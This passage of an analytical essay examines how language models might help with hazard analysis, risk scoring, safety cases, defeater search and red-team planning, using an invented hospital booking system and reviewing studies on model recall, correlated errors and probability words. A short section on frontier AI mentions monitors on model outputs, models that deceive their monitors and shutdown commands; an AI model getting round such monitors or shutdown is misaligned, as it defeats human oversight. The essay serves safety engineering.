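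A test for salience bias would again have to compare hazards that do equal harm but get unequal attention. A short search for trials from 2025 and 2026 found none that reported recall separately for mundane, structural and much-discussed hazards. Nair and colleagues came closest by sorting their 79 new failures by cause. They attributed 40 to software errors and 19 to operator errors, but calculating recall would also require a full list of the failures that could occur.

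A model can have high overall recall and still miss most mundane hazards. Suppose a system has 100 real hazards, 20 of them mundane. A model that finds 9 of the mundane hazards and all 80 of the others has an overall recall of 0.89, about the same as that of the people in Esposito and colleagues' comparison, but its recall on mundane hazards is only 0.45.

A hospital's unpublished fault log could test a model's recall as well as its estimates. Researchers would give the model a description of the software, ask it for hazards both as a free list and through STPA, and score recall separately for each type of fault. Experts would need to review any hazards the model named that weren't in the log, since a fault that hasn't happened yet can still be real.

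### Making the model answer every question

If models omit hazards that they could identify when prompted, a program can prompt for each type in turn. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that does this. For every control action, the program creates a blank for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each blank with an example or explain why none applies, so it can't silently skip a type such as timing.

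Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to AI hazard-analysis tools, including their own. The hazards they found included an unlogged request to the model, documents from different versions of the model, and a report emailed while it still contained errors. These are ordinary operational faults that a newspaper article about the dangers of AI would rarely mention.

From this work, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 principles for the tool's analyses and 8 for running it safely, and tested whether models analysing the tool's design would arrive at the same principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 and all 8. A weaker pair of models, filling in the same blanks, recovered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. Structured questions evidently help a weak model less than a strong one.

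The scores warrant some caution because the tool counted a principle as recovered if certain words appeared in the analysis, and the models could also have repeated principles from their instructions. However, Tetteh and colleagues found that an analysis with no principles in the instructions identified the most hazards of running such a tool. They also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

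The program creates blanks only for control actions in the diagram, which the model draws freely in this tool. The emphasis of the model's training text could therefore still affect what the diagram includes. A model might include the login system and the patient database but leave out the import, which would then get no blanks. The hospital could avoid this by building the diagram from an inventory of its scheduled jobs.

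Asking four questions about every control action also produces more answers to check. *OptimismBench* found that models tend to overestimate the likelihood of whichever outcome a question names, so the questions could introduce many false hazards. A hospital with 80 candidate hazards and time to deal with ten has to rank them, and the ranking can again favor the most salient ones.

### Rating the hazards

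Suppose an analyst has found both an attack on the hospital's records and a stale configuration that sends referrals to a clinic that has closed. The attack is more severe, but the configuration error happens more often and is harder to notice. If the analyst bases occurrence on the hospital's records, the stale configuration comes first by a wide margin. If a model bases occurrence on how prominent each hazard is in what people write, the order reverses:

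| Hazard | Occurrence from records (S × O × D) | Occurrence from prominence (S × O × D) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 |
| Stale configuration | 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 |

Neither mistake alone would change the order. If the model overrated only the attack, the scores would be 216 for the attack and 294 for the configuration error. If it underrated only the configuration error, they would be 108 and 126. The order changes because differences in prominence raise the attack's occurrence score and lower the configuration error's.

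The effect of the mistake also depends on how the hospital uses the scores. Nair and colleagues treated a risk priority number above 125 as high. Under that rule, the stale configuration would still count as high-risk after the mistake, by one point. But a team that started at the top of the list and ran out of time would address the attack and not the configuration.

Nair and colleagues' trial gives some evidence on how models score failures. The language models and the experts both rated the 79 new failures, and the experts didn't look at the models' scores during their discussions.

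| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models' risk numbers were three times as high as the experts'. The excess came from the severity and detection ratings, and the models rated occurrence slightly lower than the experts did. The procedure accounted for part of the excess, because when two models suggested the same failure, the team kept the version with the higher risk number.

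Average scores can't show whether the models rated prominent failures as more frequent than obscure ones. The trial's supplementary material lists the models' and experts' scores for every failure, so a researcher could check whether the models' occurrence scores exceed the experts' by more for failures that people write about more.

Experts' scores are also an unreliable standard. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, cites a study in which risk priority numbers varied by a factor of ten even among experienced assessors. Each number is the product of three scores, so if one assessor's scores are all double another's, the resulting number is eight times as large. The report adds that people have trouble separating occurrence from detection, because they disagree about when an error counts as caught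 in time.

Expert rankings can also reflect salience. Lambros and Wilson name anchoring on the previous year's ranking as one of the biases in OWASP's expert vote. But disclosure of sensitive information ranked near the top in both the vote and the incident records. A hospital might therefore trust a high score more when both expert judgment and incident records support it.

The hospital can often base the occurrence score on a count of incidents instead of judgement. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues (2025) had a model sort 254 incidents at one institution by treatment step and contributing factor. Used this way, the model organises evidence instead of estimating how often something happens, and models handle stated base rates well. The count will still be too low for faults that nobody noticed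 or reported.

### What "rare" and "unlikely" mean to a model

Many hazard logs describe probabilities in words. A model has to interpret these words when it reads a log and choose them when it writes one. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four models what percentages such words mean for medical risks. They compared the models' answers with people's answers in earlier studies and with the European Commission's guidance on describing side effects.

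| Word | People | Models | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | no definition |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 1% to 10% |

The models' interpretations were closer to the public's than to the official definitions. If a log describes failures of the nightly import as "rare", a model that interprets this as a 4.2% chance each night will predict about 15 failures a year. The official definition implies at most one every two or three years.

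Patients make larger errors than these models. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins. Their average estimate of the chance of a side effect was 18.0% when it was described as "rare" and 2.1% when they were given the equivalent number instead.

Newer models have a similar problem. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert eleven expressions into probabilities. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher figures. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. When a model writes that a failure is unlikely, a reader may therefore assume a lower probability than the model would give. The gap may be wider for negative words such as "unlikely"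 than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

A model's reading of a word like "rare" would favour famous hazards only if the word's meaning changed with the subject. If the model read every "rare" as 4%, it would inflate the probabilities of rare cyberattacks and rare import failures equally. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found some sign that meanings do change with the subject. They gave nine models, most of them small, sets of simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants, and asked them to choose one of seven labels for each set, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

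The models usually repeated their choice when they got the same prediction again, but they sometimes gave a higher probability a weaker label than a lower one. The subject alone could change how well they did. Stating the most likely value reduced the subject's effect but didn't fix the inconsistent labels. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues varied the stakes and whether the event affected one person or many. They didn't measure how much people write about each subject, so the subject's effect may have nothing to do with salience.

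People also change what these words mean depending on the hazard. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less for avalanches. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would slide. This can be reasonable, because a 10% chance of an avalanche is high for someone about to ski the slope. But if "likely" means 10% for one hazard and 70% for another, readers can't use the word to rank them. A hospital can avoid the problem by writing "9 of the last 365 nights" in its log.

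### Applying STPA to frontier AI

The companies that build the most advanced AI models may also be relying too much on the hazards that come to mind. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but don't describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. A company could be more systematic in private than its framework shows. But without a systematic method, Mylius argues, it can't be highly confident that it hasn't missed a significant risk, and any safety argument based on its list of hazards will have the same weakness.

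Mylius proposes STPA because safety depends on much more than the model. A company also has filters on user inputs, monitors on model outputs, identity checks, test teams and emergency procedures. These could each work as designed and still combine badly. Analysts can study those combinations without understanding what happens inside the model, but they would need other methods to find dangerous behaviour that starts there. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to commands such as an engineer's order to shut down a model that has stopped responding.

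The work required may be manageable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement is in hindsight and concerns an ordinary online service, where engineers can recognise a major incident, and no comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe.

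Mylius also expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the work, which would reduce the burden on experts. The experts would still need to check the diagram. A language model drafting it is unlikely to leave out the monitor, because writers on AI risk discuss at length models that deceive their monitors. It might more easily omit the rota of engineers who respond to the monitor's alarms, and then nobody would ask what happens when an alarm goes off during a change of shift.

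## Safety cases and red-team plans drafted with language models

If nobody lists a hazard, the safety case and the red-team plan will both miss it. Language models can find weak points in a written argument, but researchers have mostly tested them on claims already written down, which gives little evidence that a model would notice a missing hazard.

### An argument with a hazard removed

Suppose the invented hospital argues that its new appointment system is acceptably safe because all identified hazards are controlled. It supports this with a claim and some evidence for each hazard:

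| Identified hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal patient records | Access controls keep intruders out | Report of a simulated attack |
| Some groups of patients get later slots | Waiting times don't differ unfairly between groups | Audit of 10,000 bookings |
| The nightly import stops | Staff notice before the clinics open | Records of alarm tests |

Without the last row, the hospital still has evidence that it has controlled the other two hazards, so it is still true that all identified hazards are controlled. The top claim still rests on that statement, and every claim has evidence, so a reader who checked every line would find nothing wrong.

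The problem is a premise that the argument doesn't state. If L is the list of identified hazards, the full argument is:

1. The hospital has controlled every hazard in L.
2. L contains every serious hazard.
3. Therefore, the hospital has controlled every serious hazard.

Removing a hazard from L can make statement 2 false but not statement 1, which even an empty list would satisfy. A safety case should therefore include statement 2 as a claim with its own evidence. The hospital could attach an inventory of its scheduled jobs that shows which hazards the analysts considered for each one. The nightly import would then appear with no hazards listed.

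Drawing this safety case as a diagram doesn't reveal the missing claim either. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common notation for these diagrams, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that connects them, and circles contain evidence. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs as Judges* that a hollow diamond marks a claim the writer hasn't finished supporting. The diamond can't mark a claim that was left out of the diagram. Real safety cases are also much longer than this one. Yu and colleagues note that one for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages, and that reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do.

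Language models can draft safety cases quickly. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in templates for assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. If a template has a row for each identified hazard, a model can complete every row well without anyone noticing that a hazard was left out.

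A model can also omit part of a hazard when it rewrites a claim. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025), Gemini Pro translated 285 real claims into a simple logical form and back into English. About 13% of them lost or changed their meaning. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", which removed the only words that pointed to structural causes.

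When a model also drafts the list of hazards, its training examples could affect which ones it includes. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), work on safety cases for general-purpose AI has focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks from unacceptable capabilities. A model that imitated this work might produce a careful argument about dangerous capabilities but omit ordinary hazards, such as an outdated configuration that switches off a safety filter. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture.

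### Searching for defeaters

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. To counteract this, some engineers search for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the import alarm might go to a phone that nobody carries at night. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Technicians might have tested the alarm on an older version of the software, for example.

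A missing hazard defeats the claim that the hazard list is complete. Any safety case's list might be incomplete, so a useful defeater has to name what is missing. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, similarly contrasts a vague doubt that some factor might undermine the case with a specific doubt about how a car handles incorrect sensor readings. But to name a missing hazard, someone has to think of it, which is the same problem that the hazard analysis had. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* warns that searching for defeaters doesn't guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant ones.

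An early test of models on this task was encouraging. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. They compared the model's defeaters, or reasons a claim might not hold, with 123 written by human analysts. The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. It also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked, including having to dodge attacking birds, a real hazard for drones.

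Some of the 17 objections that GPT-3.5 missed required knowledge that the researchers hadn't given it. Others challenged an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim at the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. GPT-3.5 missed the analysts' objection that this might be the wrong signal to monitor, because a similar one could be mistaken for it. This weakness is worrying because a safety case that omits a hazard also depends on an assumption, that nothing else can go wrong. GPT-3.5 is very old, though, and current models may well be better at challenging assumptions.

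The more lasting limitation is that the researchers gave the model one claim at a time from a finished safety case. This tests whether a model can find reasons to doubt what somebody wrote. If the hospital's case has no claim about the nightly import, the model never receives a prompt about it.

Viger and colleagues built a tool that uses a model to suggest defeaters, and eight practitioners tried it while developing safety cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people, and about 30% came only from the model. The trial couldn't show how many defeaters both missed.

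When a model produces hundreds of defeaters, people have to decide which are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate this for 172 defeaters GPT-4 had written for Viger's project. Two experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. The experts agreed poorly, with Cohen's kappas from −0.02 to 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers on the defeaters the experts had mostly agreed about, tested them on the rest, and reported an average F1 of 0.84.

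That figure seems to count a score as correct if it matches either expert, which makes a high result easier to get. If one expert gives a defeater a 1 and the other gives it a 2, both answers count as correct. Against each expert separately, the preferred classifier's F1 was between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top score in 169 of 184 judgements of what was wrong and why, so it would filter out very little. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only grade defeaters that a model had already written.

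### Reviewing a whole safety case

A model given the entire argument is more likely to identify what is missing. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models checked whether each argument was comprehensible, well-formed, clearly expressed and convincing. Varying the prompts and repeating the runs produced 960 reviews.

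One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging about 2 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review, and about 3 with a plain prompt. Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the flaws in these cases, so they couldn't calculate what share of the flaws the models found.

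But some of the flaws were obvious, so they give a rough idea of recall. The pump's safety case used the same label for several claims, and it stated that "overinfusion" was mitigated without giving any evidence. The models reliably found at least half of the duplicated labels but often missed some. All four sometimes missed unsupported claims. Gemini noticed the missing evidence for overinfusion but wrongly reported that another claim with the same label also lacked evidence.

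These flaws were visible in the text the models read, but to notice a missing hazard, like the nightly import, a reviewer needs information from outside the safety case, such as the inventory of scheduled jobs. Yu and colleagues' models didn't have the documents that the safety cases referred to, and often criticised the cases for relying on them. Giving a model those documents might reduce the false criticisms and let it compare the hazards with the actual system, though the study didn't test this.

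### NASA's objections and the replies

Graydon and Lehman (2025) make the most detailed case against these tools in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. The two NASA researchers found 14 works that proposed using language models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight tested whether the idea worked, and Graydon and Lehman argue that none showed it did.

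Some of the studies asked models about notation, but the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Those arguments and defeaters came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked most of the material that aviation standards require. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain.

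They also question the purpose of searching for defeaters. Many published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should already have found. A model's defeaters may catch an omission if a company uses them as an extra check, but a company that does less hazard analysis because it has them could end up with more omissions than before. Nobody has compared the two approaches.

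People would still supervise the model, but Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising is a different task from writing and that nobody knows how well people do it. They argue that the hard part of a safety case is thinking, which a model can't do for engineers, and that saving some typing may not justify the risk. Bloomfield is more favourable to automation but shares part of this concern, because engineers come to understand a system by struggling to explain why it is safe, and a model that writes the explanation may leave them understanding less.

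The developers of these tools have a reasonable answer to some of these concerns. Viger accepts that models invent things but argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. An engineer who investigates a nonexistent problem wastes time but doesn't make the system more dangerous. Viger also proposes using the model to supplement people's own search, and practitioners found it especially useful as a check after a first pass.

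I think this answer works for what the model writes but not for what it leaves out. A team with a long list of defeaters may believe it has looked everywhere, and that confidence is false if the list is missing one. Bloomfield adds that large numbers of defeaters can swamp the important ones, and that generating them is "somewhat addictive" and can displace actual thought. Investigating false doubts can also take time away from real hazards.

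Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, responded to the NASA report by arguing that models can draft safety documents if companies restrict them to verifiable sources. This restriction should reduce invented evidence. But if none of those sources mentions the import, a model that follows the rule will leave it out.

Graydon and Lehman suggest a cheaper alternative that is worth testing. If models learn common patterns of defeaters from their training text, people could use checklists of those patterns instead. A checklist with the line "a scheduled job stops without an error" would prompt every team to consider that failure, as guide words do in a HAZOP. A fair trial would compare people with a checklist, people with a model and people with neither.

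### Asking a second model

A hospital could ask one model to list hazards and another to find what the list is missing. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same hazards. Suppose each model alone would miss 20% of them. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 4%. If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, together they will miss 10%.

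Models tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Upgrading the second model may therefore make it a less independent check.

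Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and the graders tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Similarly, a model that would have left the nightly import off its own hazard list might approve a list that omits it.

Taking a vote among more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A hospital could instead combine several models' hazard lists and keep items that only one model named, but the benefit depends on people being able to recognise the good suggestions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guessers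 would include a correct answer to 98.7% of questions with four options.

Answers to open-ended requests resemble hazard lists more closely. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 such requests, including one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity by converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs from the whole collection of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

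That comparison makes the answers look more alike than they are, because the answers in a random pair usually respond to different requests. Any two lists of risks for hospital software will be more similar to each other than to a metaphor about time, even if they have no risk in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but some remains after accounting for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

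Neither Kim and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured omitted hazards. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't give the chance that a second model will miss something the first one missed. Similar wording can also hide an important difference, since two lists may share nine risks out of ten but differ on the most important one.

### Estimating what both models missed

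Bloomfield tried an ecologist's method for estimating how many defeaters neither of two models had found. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later catches some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With *n₁* items on one list, *n₂* on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

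N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) of the claims in a software project's report. The models listed about 40, from which Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70. Bloomfield calls this estimate speculative and warns that models with similar training data aren't independent samples. The models missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class.

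Salience would bias this estimate in a predictable direction. Suppose a system has 50 famous hazards, each with a 70% chance of appearing on a model's list, and 50 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Two models that work separately would produce these results on average:

| Hazards | Total | On each list | On both lists | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 35 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
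| Obscure | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 25 | 45 |

The formula gives 40 × 40 / 25, or 64 hazards. The two lists together contain 55 different hazards, so the hospital would conclude that it had missed about nine. It would actually have missed 45, nearly all of them obscure. This underestimate occurs when both models tend to list the same hazards, even if neither copies the other.

### Dividing the testing time

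A red team that works from a skewed list can waste much of its time. Suppose a system has a famous type of failure that carries 30 units of expected harm and an obscure type that carries 70. The team has 100 hours, and after *t* hours of testing for either type, it has found this share of that type's harm:

1 − exp(−t/50)

The first hours find the most, and later hours find less and less. The total depends on how the team divides its time:

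| Hours on famous / obscure type | Famous harm found | Obscure harm found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 25.9 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 80 / 20, by prominence | 23.9 | 23.1 | 47.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 19.0 | 44.2 | 63.2 |
| 30 / 70, by harm | 13.5 | 52.7 | 66.3 |

Dividing the time by harm finds about 40% more than dividing it by prominence, and is very close to the best possible division. An even split does nearly as well and doesn't require the team to know anything about the harms. Dividing the time fairly evenly between types of failure is therefore sensible when nobody trusts the estimates. But this works only for types on the list. If the plan omits the obscure type, the team finds about 26 units and has no reason to think it missed anything.

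The exact numbers assume that both types of failure are equally easy to test. If half of the tests for the famous failure duplicated others, 80 hours of them would achieve only what 40 hours of distinct tests would, and the prominence split would yield about 40 units instead of 47. A model asked for a thousand tests could easily produce hundreds of versions of one well-known attack. A short search found no study of how varied tests written by language models are, or whether they cover mundane and structural failures.

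Prominence can be a fair guide to risk when people cause the failure on purpose, because attackers also read the news and research, and publicity about a technique can encourage more of them to try it. Suppose this raises the harm from the famous type to 80 units and leaves 20 for the obscure type. A red team would then find about 70 units with the 80/20 split and about 51 with the 30/70 split. But attackers may move to lesser-known techniques once companies defend against the famous one, so prominence is a better guide to the next few months than to the next few years.

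Publicity has no such effect on the nightly import, because writing about expired passwords doesn't make a password more likely to expire. A team could therefore use publicity as one input when it estimates the risk of attacks, but ignore it for accidental faults.

### Practices for drafting and review

One simple precaution is to record where each hazard came from. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for defeaters, based on a review of 46 papers. The form records whether a person or a tool found the defeater, how they found it, what assumptions it depends on, and what risk remains after the team has dealt with it. If a hospital did the same for hazards, a reviewer could see, for example, that 18 of 20 had come from one model and look harder for what that model might have missed.

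Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the form on a drone and a molecular device, but they haven't yet studied how other people use it. Whether such records reduce omissions is untested. Gohar and colleagues warn that a company could choose defeaters selectively to make its case look robust. A complete record of 20 trivial hazards would not reveal a serious one that somebody left out.

It also makes sense for people to write their own list of hazards before they see the model's. Viger's trial supports using both, because people and the model each found defeaters that the other didn't. A person who starts from a polished list of ten risks may just edit it, and the hospital then loses any hazards they would have thought of on their own. The technician who restarts the import at 3 a.m. would probably put the import first. But the trial didn't compare people who wrote their lists before seeing the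 model's with people who wrote them afterwards, so the benefit of this order is untested.

Neither precaution measures how much a hospital is still missing, but seeding the exercise with known hazards could. An engineer would plant faults in a copy of the design, for example by scheduling the referral upload an hour after the import that depends on it, and then count how many the model finds. Testers could check a red-team plan the same way, using a copy of the software. The duplicated labels in Yu and colleagues' study worked like accidental seeds and showed that models missed some plainly visible flaws. Nobody seems to have tested seeding on hazard lists drafted by models.

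The seeds would have to resemble the hazards that people are likely to overlook. In the earlier example, a hospital that planted only famous hazards would measure a recall of 70%, although the model's recall was 40% overall and 10% for obscure hazards. The hospital would also need many seeds. By the rule of three, which surgeons use to estimate the risk of complications they haven't yet seen, a model that found all 60 planted faults could still miss up to about 5% of faults of the same kind.
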